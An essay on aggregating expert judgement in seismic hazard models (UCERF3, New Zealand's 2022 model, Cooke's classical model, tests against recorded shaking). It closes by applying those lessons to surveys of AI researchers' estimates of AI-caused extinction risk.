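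These results cover only the earthquakes themselves. To estimate shaking, Powers and colleagues added five ground-motion models and three further branches, which leave each model's prediction as it is (weight 0.63), raise it (0.185) or lower it (0.185). This brings the tree to 21,600 paths. For each of 40 sites, they then changed one choice at a time and ranked the effects. The ground-motion choices were among the most influential. In Los Angeles, the three added branches had the largest effect, and the spread between paths was much larger than the change in the official estimate between 2008 and 2014.

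This kind of ranking doesn't account for the weights, so an unlikely alternative can look important. It is most useful for showing where a change of mind would affect the results.

The 2023 national model extended the method across the western United States. Milner and Field, in *A Comprehensive Fault-System Inversion Approach*, describe how it covers a wide range of views about segmentation, the tendency of ruptures to stop at particular points along a fault. Every weighted path in UCERF3 had treated segmentation the same way. Jordan, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Panel Review of the USGS 2023 Conterminous U.S. Time-Independent Earthquake Rupture Forecast*, assessed the draft and joined the developers in exercises to check it. Field, Milner and colleagues (2024), in *The USGS 2023 Conterminous U.S. time‐independent earthquake rupture forecast*, discuss the possible limitation that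 the same branch weights may not suit every measure of hazard and risk. A model might be reliable for moderate shaking and poor for rare, extreme shaking, but it has only one weight.

### Keeping experts whole or mixing their branches

Breaking a problem into components creates a difficulty that averaging whole estimates avoids. Suppose a disaster requires two steps, and an analyst equally trusts two experts who estimate the probability of the first step and the probability of the second if the first happens. Expert A puts both probabilities at 0.9, and expert B puts both at 0.1.

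If the analyst multiplies each expert's own probabilities together before averaging across experts, A's overall probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and B's is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The mean is 0.41.

The analyst could instead build a tree with A's and B's values as equally weighted branches at each step. This gives four paths:

| First step | Second step | Path weight | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
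| A: 0.9 | A: 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| A: 0.9 | B: 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| B: 0.1 | A: 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| B: 0.1 | B: 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The mean is now 0.25, although neither expert has changed their mind. Half the weight has gone to combinations that neither believes.

The gap grows quickly with the number of steps. With six steps and the same two experts, keeping each expert's estimates together gives 27%, while mixing them gives 1.6%. Mixing can also raise the overall probability. If A had given 0.9 and 0.1 for two steps, and B had given 0.1 and 0.9, each expert's overall probability would be 0.09, but the mixed tree would give 0.25.

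Which answer is right depends on why the experts disagree. If A is more pessimistic about both steps for one underlying reason, then learning that A was right about the first step should make us trust A about the second, and the experts should stay whole. If the two steps raise unrelated questions, A may well be right about one and B about the other, so mixing makes sense. Let $c$ be the probability that whichever expert is right about the first step is also right about the second. The mean is then

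$$0.41c + 0.09(1-c)$$

This gives 0.41 when $c$ is 1, 0.25 when $c$ is 0.5, and 0.35 when $c$ is 0.8. A logic tree can represent any of these cases, because the weights at the second step can depend on the branch taken at the first. Analysts have to choose a value of $c$, and using the same weights on every branch means choosing 0.5.

Seismologists can worry less about mixing experts' estimates, because much of their arithmetic is addition. Suppose expert A expects 0.9 earthquakes per century on each of two faults, expert B expects 0.1, and the two get equal weight. The mean total is 1.0 whether or not the analyst allows combinations that use A for one fault and B for the other. Allowing them only narrows the spread. In the UCERF3 tree, a path that uses one slip-rate model, such as NeoKinema, for one fault uses it for every fault in the state. The tree also sorts the ambiguous faults into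 two maps, which Field and colleagues acknowledge creates artificial correlations between faults. They accepted this because each extra map would have added 720 paths, and their hazard calculations suggested that two were enough for the usual purposes.

Where two choices clearly depended on each other, the team merged them. The scaling relationships combine a formula for magnitude with a formula for slip, and some of these formulas are incompatible. One pair, for example, implies that long ruptures extend to unreasonable depths. The team therefore listed five acceptable pairs at a single branching point. An argument about AI catastrophe that multiplies the probabilities of several steps also needs to account for dependence between them, and mistakes about that dependence would change the mean as well as the spread.

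### Are the weights probabilities?

The formula for the mean uses the law of total probability, which requires the branches to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, meaning that exactly one of them must be right. Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, question whether real trees can meet this requirement. Zanetti and colleagues add that the two conditions conflict. Including more models makes the list more complete but also makes overlap between them more likely. The problem is less serious for parameters, since two values of the same parameter can't both be correct and a list of values can cover the plausible range.

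Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that this is an obstacle only for people who think a branch represents a "true" model. Musson interprets a branch's weight as the probability that its model is the one that should be used. On this reading, exactly one model on the list should be used, so the weights can properly sum to one.

This interpretation justifies the weights, but it doesn't fully justify the mean. An analyst might be certain that a model giving 1% is the best available, yet think that every available model leaves out something important. The tree then has one branch with a weight of one, and it returns 1%, which the analyst doesn't believe. To apply the law of total probability, the analyst needs the probability of the event *given that this model is the best one on the list*. That equals the model's estimate only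 if the best model is also roughly right. Seismologists can check this to some extent against the earthquakes since 1850. There is no such record for AI catastrophe, so it matters much more whether a weight means "probably right" or "better than the others".

Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, go further and argue that a hazard logic tree isn't a probability tree at all. In their example, Tim has two biased coins, which land heads with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, and Tom has three, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. If someone picks Tim or Tom at random and then one of his coins at random before every toss, heads will come up 54% of the time in the long run. But an earthquake analyst faces one unknown coin, tossed again and again. Its long-run frequency of heads will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, so the mean of the tree, 54%, is not the true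 hazard.

They are right about the long-run frequency, but 54% is still the correct probability for the next toss, even with a single unknown coin. Errors arise when someone uses the mean for repeated events. The chance of two heads in a row from the unknown coin is 33%, but squaring the mean gives 29%. The mean can be used without this error for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

Marzocchi and colleagues propose an approach they call ensemble modelling, which treats the paths' results as a sample from a wider distribution and fits a smooth curve to them. In an example with a 15-path tree for two Italian cities, they calculate a 13% chance that the truth lies outside the range of the paths' results. A smooth curve extends beyond that range. At Redding, the analyst has to decide whether the gap between the humps is real. A curve with a single hump could fill the gap if the two maps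 are just two extremes, but the curve should keep both humps if no reasonable model would fall between them.

The ensemble view has the advantage that nobody needs to believe one of the models is exactly right. However, it assumes the models are an unbiased sample of the reasonable possibilities. That is a strong assumption when the scientists who build them share data, methods and teachers, and curve-fitting can't correct a mistake they all make.

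### Duplicates and gaps

If two models are nearly the same, giving each its own branch counts one idea twice. If one model gives 1% and another gives 10%, their equally weighted mean is 5.5%. Adding a slightly modified copy of the 10% model and weighting all three equally raises the mean to 7% without any new evidence.

Something similar happens inside UCERF3, where the five scaling relationships have equal weights but use only three formulas for magnitude. Ellsworth B and a modified version of Shaw's formula each appear twice, so each has a weight of 0.4. Hanks and Bakun's formula appears once and has a weight of 0.2, but it would have had a third if the team had weighted the formulas equally. Equal weights are less neutral than they look because they depend on how the analyst draws up the list.

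One remedy is to weight families of models first and then divide each family's weight among its members, as the team in effect did with its 60/40 split between geology and satellite data. Experts who reason alike can be grouped in the same way, and both kinds of grouping require judgement about which members belong together.

Gaps are more dangerous than duplicates because they don't show up in the results. In 1988 an earlier working group left out the possibility that California's two largest historical earthquakes, those of 1857 and 1906, might recur. For places such as Sacramento, where most of the hazard comes from earthquakes off the known faults, the previous forecast, UCERF2, had only one path, compared with 18 in UCERF3. UCERF2 therefore showed no spread from this source, although seismologists were far from certain about it. UCERF3 added a map that UCERF2 lacked, so the older tree's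 fractiles could not account for it. Mainly because of that map, the shaking that has a 2% chance of occurring within 50 years at Redding is 2.3 times as strong in UCERF3 as in UCERF2.

UCERF3 also has gaps. The team gave no weight to the hypothesis that every individual fault follows the Gutenberg-Richter law, because it could not fit the data, "not even close", but warned that the consequences for hazard would be considerable if the hypothesis turned out to be correct. The team also gave no weight to some other options, including a less constrained way of solving for the rupture rates, partly because it ran out of time. A zero weight can therefore mean either that the data refute a model or that nobody had time to test it. The published tree still shows the zero-weighted options, so that an analyst studying a particular site can restore them.

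The three ground-motion branches that Powers and colleagues describe are meant to allow for a gap in the data behind all five ground-motion models. Five research groups built the models independently but from the same database, which contains few recordings made close to large earthquakes. The models' agreement could therefore easily make the predictions look more certain than they were. The USGS used judgement to widen the range of predictions, most of all where recordings were scarcest. In Los Angeles, this adjustment had more influence than the choice between the five models, even though it came from none of them.

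### Mean or fractile

Even people who accept a tree and its weights disagree about which number a decision-maker should take from it. McGuire, Cornell and Toro, who wrote *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, hold that the mean is the hazard, and so does Musson. Marzocchi and colleagues contrast this view with that of Abrahamson and Bommer, who describe the hazard by the percentiles of the tree's results. Zanetti and colleagues also count Bommer and Scherbaum among those who favour percentiles, such as the 85th or 90th.

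If the weights are probabilities, the probability of the event is the weighted mean, and anyone who uses the 85th percentile instead is acting on a probability they don't hold. The mean also works in cost-benefit analysis. If an accident would kill 1,000 people, the expected number of deaths per year is 1,000 times the mean frequency, and expected deaths can be added across plants, whereas percentiles can't.

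Supporters of fractiles can point out that the mean represents a different level of confidence in each study. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, the mean lies at the 69th percentile when the standard deviation of their natural logarithms is 1, at the 84th when it is 2, and at the 93rd when it is 3. Under a rule based on the mean, the less seismologists know about a site, the higher the percentile at which its design value is set. A supporter of the mean would answer that a site that may be very dangerous deserves more protection. That answer is convincing only if the high branches deserve their weight, and Livermore's largely did not.

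A small change in weights can also move a fractile a long way. In the earlier example, two models give frequencies of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 per year. Raising the weight on the higher one from 10% to 16% moves the 85th percentile from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, while the mean moves only from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 600. This is most likely to matter when experts fall into two distant camps, as they do on AI.

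Much of this dispute is about what the weights mean. If they are probabilities, a person who needs one number for a decision should use the mean. If the paths are only a sample of reasonable models, then, as Marzocchi and colleagues say, the mean represents them no better than the median does. Either way, there is good reason to publish the spread too, which the USGS typically has not done. Two sites may have the same mean hazard but very different spreads, and the estimate for the site with the wider spread is more likely to change when seismologists learn more.

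## New Zealand's 2022 hazard model: weighting experts by test, and checking hazard estimates against earthquakes

New Zealand tested the experts for its 2022 national seismic hazard model and gave more weight to those who did well, a method called *performance weighting*. The model informs the country's building code and its estimates of earthquake losses. In California, a committee settled the branch weights by discussion, and at Livermore the experts rated their own expertise.

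### How Cooke's classical model scores an expert

The New Zealand team used the *classical model*, which the mathematician Roger Cooke published in 1991. Experts first answer *test questions* from their own field. The analyst knows the answers, or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives several percentiles, such as a value that the truth has a 10% chance of falling below, a median, and a value it has a 10% chance of exceeding.

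These three values mark off four intervals. If an expert judges uncertainty well, the true answers to ten questions should fall into the intervals roughly in the proportions 1, 4, 4 and 1. The *calibration score* is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were accurate would miss these proportions at least as badly through bad luck alone. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out this measure and the one that goes with it. For $n$ questions, with expected shares $p_i$ and observed shares $s_i$, the calibration score is

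$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2n\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also calculates an *information score*. For each question, the analyst takes a span that covers every expert's values and the true answer, plus a margin. If $r_i$ is the share of that span lying in interval $i$, the expert's information on the question is $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/r_i)$, and the analyst averages this over all questions. The score is high when an expert puts most of the probability into a small part of the span.

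An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off, often 0.05, get no weight.

Suppose two experts answer ten questions, each rescaled so that its span runs from 0 to 100, and both always put their median at 50:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | 30, 50, 70 | 45, 50, 55 |
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
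| Calibration score | 1.00 | 0.054 |
| Information score | 0.33 | 1.36 |
| Product | 0.33 | 0.074 |
| Weight | 82% | 18% |

B's ranges are a quarter as wide as A's, which makes B about four times as informative. But six of the ten true answers lie outside B's ranges, when only two should. A's calibration score is about 18 times B's, which outweighs B's advantage in informativeness, so A gets most of the weight. If A gives a ground-motion model 20% of the branch weight and B gives it 70%, equal weighting gives it 45% and performance weighting gives it 29%. Performance weighting is still a linear pool, with weights based on how the experts did on the test questions.

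The scores are sensitive to luck. If one more true answer had landed outside B's ranges, B's calibration score would have fallen from 0.054 to 0.007, and the cut-off would have reduced B's weight from 18% to zero. Cooke's theory needs some cut-off to ensure that experts do best in the long run by stating their honest beliefs. Analysts often pick the cut-off that gives the pooled answers the best score on the test questions, which can give all the weight to two members of a ten-person panel.

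A test like this would have been a better basis for Livermore's weighting of the fifth expert than the size of the panel. But it would still have scored the expert rather than the attenuation model, and someone who judges uncertainty well in general can be wrong about a particular model.

### What the scores did in New Zealand

In *The 2022 Aotearoa New Zealand National Seismic Hazard Model*, Gerstenberger, Bora and colleagues describe how the team combined testing with two years of open argument. Between 50 and 60 scientists and engineers built the component models in working groups, where proponents and opponents of each model presented their cases. A 17-member advisory group, about half scientists and half engineers and insurance specialists, reviewed the work throughout. Fifteen experts then weighted the branches for earthquake rates, and nine weighted those for ground motion. The team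 did not seek consensus on the weights because it thought doing so was neither reasonable nor helpful.

All of them came from the project team or its advisory group, because outsiders could not have learned enough about the models in time, so some of the reviewers could also set weights. Gail Atkinson and Peter Stafford, who each built one of the new ground-motion models, sat on the advisory group. A SSHAC study would separate its reviewers from its evaluators more strictly.

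The experts took the test in two 90-minute online workshops. The questions measured how well they judged the limits of their own knowledge. Before weighting any branches, the experts learned how overconfident or underconfident they had been. That feedback probably improved their later answers, but it also made the scores a poorer guide to those answers, since an expert who learns of their overconfidence may well correct for it.

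The team thought that the choice of questions could bias the scores, and it wanted strong evidence before moving away from equal weights, so it reduced the statistical power of the calibration test. The usual way to do this is to score the test as if it had fewer questions. In the example above, counting ten questions as five raises B's calibration score from 0.054 to 0.28 and leaves A's at 1. But B, the overconfident expert, is still four times as informative as A, so B's weight rises to 53%. Reducing the power brings the weights closer to equal only if the experts' information scores are similar.

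Good test questions are also hard to write. GNS Science, the New Zealand research institute that led the hazard model, had used the same method for a study of carbon storage, in which 12 experts assessed about 130 probabilities. Writing the test questions took a great deal of time, and getting the experts to accept them was a struggle. Hazard models have a further problem. A test question has a true answer, such as a measured quantity, but nobody can look up the right weight for a branch. The method assumes that experts who do well on the test questions are also good at judging weights.

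The resulting weights were fairly even. Bradley, Bora and colleagues (2024) report them for three types of earthquake in *The Ground-Motion Characterization Model for the 2022 New Zealand National Seismic Hazard*. For shallow earthquakes in the crust, Atkinson's and Stafford's models together got about two-thirds of the weight, and five older models shared the rest equally, as the team had agreed in advance. For the two types of earthquake in subduction zones, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another, the experts could favour any of four models, but each model ended up with close to a quarter of the weight. Bradley and colleagues think many experts simply proposed equal weights.

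Bora, Bradley and colleagues (2024), in *Hazard Sensitivities Associated with Ground-Motion Characterization Modeling*, recalculated the hazard with equal weights on all the ground-motion models. The calculated level of shaking changed by 0% to 5%, depending on the place. This is surprisingly little, given that equal weighting cuts the combined share of Atkinson's and Stafford's models of crustal earthquakes from two-thirds to two-sevenths. Bora and colleagues attribute the small change partly to the wide range of predictions within Stafford's model.

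The comparison is between two sets of model weights, so it doesn't isolate the effect of scoring the experts. But if the hazard estimate barely changes with the ground-motion weights, how the team scored the experts who set those weights can't have affected it much either.

Other decisions mattered far more:

- In Wellington, the estimate for one measure of rare, strong shaking is twice as high with only the models adapted to New Zealand as with only the international ones.
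- The team adjusted several published models to allow for local geology and soft soils, which lowered the hazard by 10% to 30% in the areas affected. It had theoretical reasons and some data for doing this, but it acted partly because the unadjusted results looked unrealistically high.
- Between the 2010 and 2022 models, the estimated shaking rose by anything from nothing to a factor of more than three.

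The 2010 model used a single ground-motion model and no logic tree. At the main places that Gerstenberger and colleagues compare, the 2010 hazard curve mostly lies near or below the 10th percentile of the 2022 curves. After compiling a database with about eight times as many recordings as the previous one, the team found that the old ground-motion model underestimated most kinds of shaking. Weighting experts could not have corrected this, because the 2010 model included no alternative ground-motion models to weight.

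### Scoring the models as well as the people

The quality of an expert's ranges is only indirect evidence about a hazard model. Italy's 2019 model, MPS19, also used direct evidence. Meletti, Marzocchi and colleagues (2021), in *The new Italian Seismic Hazard Model (MPS19)*, weighted models of earthquake rates and of ground motion using both structured sessions with experts and quantitative testing. Visini, Meletti and colleagues (2022), in *An updated area-source seismogenic model (MA4) for seismic hazard of Italy*, count 11 groups of inputs for MPS19 on earthquake rates alone.

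Bayes' rule shows how far such data should shift the weights. Suppose two models have equal weight. For the number of times a set of recording stations will register strong shaking over some period, the first model gives an expected count of four and the second gives eight. If the stations register it five times, that result is 1.7 times as likely under the first model, so the weights should move from 50/50 to 63/37. Experts still have to judge how far the record represents the future.

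New Zealand also tested its component models against data, but it used the results mainly to choose and build the models that its experts then weighted. For earthquakes away from known faults, the team combined several kinds of evidence in the proportions that best forecast earthquakes in seven ten-year periods between 1951 and 2020. Most of those earthquakes happened in the country's active regions, so the fit is little guide to quiet ones such as Auckland. For quiet regions, the team added a deliberately coarse model, with a uniform earthquake rate across each of a few large zones, and used it as a floor. This floor was the main reason that Auckland's estimated hazard rose. The team also corrected for short records giving rates that are too low, a tendency seen in the quieter parts of both New Zealand and Japan.

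In both countries, the earthquakes used to test a model are often ones its builders had used, or at least knew about, so a good result is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. The Italian area-source model also needed expert judgement or ad hoc assumptions in a few places where data were scarce, and those places also have the least data for testing.

### Does performance weighting beat equal weighting?

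Most experts do badly on Cooke's test. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* covers 33 applications of the method between 2006 and March 2015, in which less than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. This is the best argument for testing experts, because most of those on the panels were presumably chosen for the usual reasons, such as seniority and a strong publication record.

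Performance weights, which are based on the experts' scores, beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017). But this comparison uses the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, so it is bound to overstate the benefit. Analysts want to know how the weights perform on questions that played no part in setting them. The target questions would be ideal, but their answers rarely become available.

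Robert Clemen pressed this objection in 2008, when Cooke and Goossens published their database of earlier studies. He left out one test question at a time, calculated the weights from the others, and scored the pooled answer to the missing question. Performance weights had no reliable advantage when scored this way. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke 2013) discusses this and other attempts to split the questions.

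Cooke rightly objects to leaving out one question at a time. After the seventh miss, expert B has a calibration score of 0.007. If the analyst leaves out a question that B missed on the low side, the score rises to 0.023. If the analyst leaves out one whose answer fell between B's median and 90th percentile, the score falls to 0.003. The procedure therefore gives B the most weight on the questions that B got wrong, which puts performance weighting at a disadvantage.

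Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tried every way of dividing the questions into a training set and a test set, rather than relying on single omissions, and their results favoured performance weights. Colson and Cooke then focused on splits that use 80% of the questions for training. Performance weighting had the higher product of calibration and information in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in a thousand tries.

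On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted pool scored higher on that product because its ranges were much narrower, even though they were less reliable. Its information was about double that of the equal-weight pool, but its calibration was only about 75% as high. That is a good trade for someone planning a budget, but it may be a bad one for someone deciding how strong to make a nuclear plant, because there the harm comes from events outside the range.

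A later analysis, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), covers 530 experts and 580 test questions. It tests whether differences between experts are due to luck by repeatedly shuffling answers among members of the same panel. Shuffled panels almost never show differences as large as those in the real panels, so some experts consistently perform better than others. The analysis also compares ways of getting a single best estimate, and averaging the experts' medians does worst. Compared with that method, pooling their whole distributions with equal weights and then taking the median reduces the error by 46%, and pooling them with performance weights reduces it by 65%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from asking experts for distributions and pooling those, which an analyst can do without testing anyone.

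On balance, the evidence favours performance weighting for questions like the test questions. Much of it comes from Cooke and close collaborators, but they have published the data, and critics have reanalysed it. Performance weighting is harder to justify for rare catastrophes, because test questions mostly concern quantities that somebody has already measured, and ten or so answers cannot show whether an expert's estimate of 1 in 1,000 should have been 1 in 100,000. A panel on AI could be tested on short-range questions about AI progress, but the test would still measure something different from what the panel has to judge.

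### Hazard maps against real shaking

Seismologists can check a hazard curve against recorded shaking, whatever weights a team used to produce it. Gerstenberger and colleagues report that Mark Stirling and colleagues did this for the New Zealand model. They compared how often instruments around the country had recorded shaking above 0.1g and 0.2g with the forecast rates, allowing for the spread across the logic tree. Most stations were consistent with the forecasts. The exceptions reflected major earthquake sequences, such as the one that struck Christchurch, which the model does not represent explicitly. Stronger shaking was too rare to test, and Gerstenberger and colleagues draw only cautious conclusions.

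Longer records exist where people wrote down the damage. Meletti and colleagues checked the Italian model against instrument recordings of shaking from recent decades and against intensities that historians and seismologists inferred from older accounts of cracked walls and fallen chimneys. Intensity is a cruder measure, but it extends the test back a few centuries.

Seth Stein, Robert Geller and Mian Liu took a much harsher view in a 2012 paper on why earthquake hazard maps often fail. The earthquakes in Wenchuan in 2008, Haiti in 2010 and Tohoku in 2011 devastated areas that the maps had shown as relatively safe. The Japanese national map had not allowed for a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku. In 2017 Francesco Mulargia, Philip Stark and Geller argued that probabilistic hazard analysis conflicts with what is known of earthquake physics, that nobody has validated it by objective testing,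 and that no existing method reliably estimates seismic hazard.

Defenders of the maps, including Thomas Hanks, Gregory Beroza and Shinji Toda, replied that the critics had misread what a probabilistic map means. A common type of map shows the level of shaking that each place has a 10% chance of exceeding in 50 years. If the map is right, shaking should exceed the mapped level at about 10% of places in that time, and some of those places will be in areas of low hazard. A list of disasters, compiled after the fact, includes those places but omits the much larger number where nothing unusual happened.

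This reply is correct about single earthquakes, but it doesn't justify the Japanese map. Leaving out magnitude 9 earthquakes off Tohoku was a modeling error, the same kind as the missing branches in California's older forecasts. The reply also implies that one event can almost never refute a map, so the dispute can only be settled by counting events over many places and long periods.

In 2016, Edward Brooks, Stein and Bruce Spencer tested Japan's national hazard maps against a 510-year record of shaking. They compared them with two deliberately uninformative maps, one that gave the whole country the same hazard and one that shuffled the mapped values at random between places. Both uninformative maps better predicted the fraction of places where shaking exceeded the mapped level, but the national maps more closely matched the strongest shaking at each place.

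The two results are compatible. A uniform map can get the overall fraction right without showing where the danger lies, just as a forecaster who always gives the long-run average can be well calibrated. The Japanese maps did contain information about where the danger lies, but their overall level was off. Either result alone would have been misleading, so the claim that hazard maps fail is partly right for Japan but too broad in general.

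### Testing a 10,000-year estimate

Nuclear regulators care about shaking with a return period of around 10,000 years, and instrument records are nearly useless for testing estimates of how often it occurs. At a single site, 50 years of records would have a 0.5% chance of including such shaking. If the true frequency were ten times higher, the chance would still be only about 5%, so a record without such shaking is likely either way. If a model with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year and a model with 1 in 100,000 start with equal weight, then by Bayes' rule 50 years without such shaking lower the first model's weight only from 50% to 49.9%.

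Combining sites is of limited help. New Zealand's new database has recordings from 359 locations. If each had operated for 20 years, they would provide about 7,200 site-years, in which shaking with a 10,000-year return period should occur about 0.7 times. Rejecting an annual frequency of 1 in 10,000 at the usual 5% level would take roughly 30,000 site-years without an occurrence. Even that figure assumes that the sites are independent, but one large earthquake shakes dozens of them at once. A combined test also checks only the average across sites, so a model could pass while overestimating the hazard at half of them and underestimating it at the rest.

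Tests at 0.1g and 0.2g therefore test the part of the hazard curve that covers weaker, more frequent shaking. They support the model's estimates for stronger, rarer shaking only if it extrapolates correctly from the weaker levels. The New Zealand database is still short of the recordings that matter most for that extrapolation, those made within 50 km of earthquakes above magnitude 6.

A few natural features provide longer records. A *precariously balanced rock* is a boulder that moderate shaking would topple. Geologists can estimate how strong the shaking would have to be, and can use isotopes that cosmic rays create in exposed surfaces to estimate how long the rock has stood there. Suppose a rock has stood for 10,000 years, and a hazard model implies that shaking strong enough to topple it occurs once in 1,000 years on average. The rock's chance of surviving that long would be $e^{-10}$,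 or about 1 in 22,000, so the model is almost certainly wrong. If the model implies a return period of 10,000 years, the chance is $e^{-1}$, or 37%, and the rock's survival is very weak evidence about whether the model is right.

In 2020, Anna Rood and colleagues applied this reasoning to rocks near the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. They rejected the branches of the hazard model that were inconsistent with the rocks' survival, which lowered the mean estimate of the 10,000-year shaking by 27% and reduced its uncertainty by 49%. Much of the original spread had therefore come from branches that no instrument could have ruled out. Few other methods can test estimates of such rare events against evidence.

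A standing rock can show that a hazard estimate is too high, but there is no matching evidence to show that one is too low, because a toppled boulder looks like any other boulder. The result also depends on the rock having been fragile for the whole period. If erosion had exposed it only 2,000 years ago, its chance of surviving under the first model would have been 14%, which is too high to reject the model.

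None of these tests isolates the benefit of the SSHAC process itself. They score a finished hazard estimate, which depends on the data and the available models as well as on how the team organized its experts. New Zealand changed all three between 2010 and 2022. An international panel reviewed and approved the New Zealand procedures, but it judged how the team had worked, not whether the forecasts were accurate. A clean test would compare two teams with the same data, only one of which followed the SSHAC process, at enough sites and for long enough to see whose estimates were more accurate. For 10,000-year shaking, that would take longer than the lifetime of anyone now alive.

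A weaker test, available much sooner, is to compare a study's range with the results of later studies. If the study has captured the range of defensible interpretations, as the SSHAC process intends, later studies with better data should usually fall inside it. New Zealand's 2010 model could not be tested this way because it gave no range, but the 2022 model can be. If the next revision's estimates fall outside the 2022 model's 10th to 90th percentile range at many more than a fifth of sites, the 2022 experts were overconfident despite their training.

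## Surveys of AI researchers: what an average of responses contains

Nobody can check an estimate of AI catastrophe risk against an instrument record or a balanced rock, as seismologists can with earthquake hazard. The most widely quoted estimates come from surveys of AI researchers.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the best-known survey in October 2023. It emailed everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and according to the *FAQ* about its methods, the invitation did not mention risk.

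Each respondent got one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or period they covered. The last column comes from the journal version of the paper (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
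|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

Extinction through loss of control is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet its mean and median estimates were higher in 2023, as in 2022. The 2023 means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The two averages can't both be right, although no individual contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both questions.

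The median doubled from 5% to 10% after only a small shift in responses. Many people answered exactly 5% and many others 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other when the share giving 10% or more passes one half. That share rose by only four points.

All respondents also received a fourth question. They had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The assumption and the broader category should both raise the answer, but the mean for "extremely bad" was only 9%. Dividing the total among five outcomes probably led people to give the worst one less probability. A regulator who had promised to act at 10% would act on the mean from the general extinction question but not on this one.

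### Who supplies the 16.2%

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalysed the 1,321 answers to the general question. The middle 90% of them range from 0% to 70%.

Half of the respondents gave 5% or less. Their answers account for at most 2.5 of the mean's 16.2 percentage points, so the other half's answers account for at least 85% of the mean. The 25th and 75th percentiles are 19 points apart, most likely at 1% and 20%. If those are the values, the highest quarter of answers averaged between 39% and 54% and accounts for between 60% and 84% of the mean.

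The highest twentieth of respondents, about 66 people, gave 70% or more. If they had all given 5% instead, the mean would have been between about 11.5% and 13%, and the median would still have been 5%. Their answers had a much weaker effect than the fifth expert's at Livermore, because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while his frequencies had no upper limit. Some respondents answered 0% and others 100%, so calculating the geometric mean of odds requires altering their answers first.

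The extinction estimates also moved oddly little between surveys. From 2022 to 2023, the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but the mean answer to the general extinction question went only from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the median stayed at 5%. If respondents had derived their estimates from a model in which less time means fewer safeguards, a 13-year shift should have made some difference. Perhaps most of them don't think timing matters much, or perhaps their answers reflect a general level of worry. The averages are consistent with either explanation.

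### Newer surveys of other people

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, and Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026. More recent surveys have mostly asked different groups.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the general question to the audience at a Harvard event. Beforehand, the median answer was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group made up largely of junior AI professionals, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes. In the 2023 survey, 38% of researchers gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Two years of AI progress may account for some of these differences, and the Harvard question had different wording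 and fixed answer bands. The Harvard audience also chose to attend an event on AI risk and was not a sample of AI researchers, so its median would be a poor update of the 5%.

Kauk also put the general question to 241 language models. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models agree more closely than the human experts do, but Kauk doubts that their answers are independent judgements, since the models have probably absorbed the published surveys. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Adding 241 such answers to a panel would mostly count the old surveys again.

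### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The largest recent exercise on AI catastrophe used the *Delphi method*, in which experts give individual estimates over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through direct invitations, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

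Each expert rated only those of the 24 risks they felt qualified to judge, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy.

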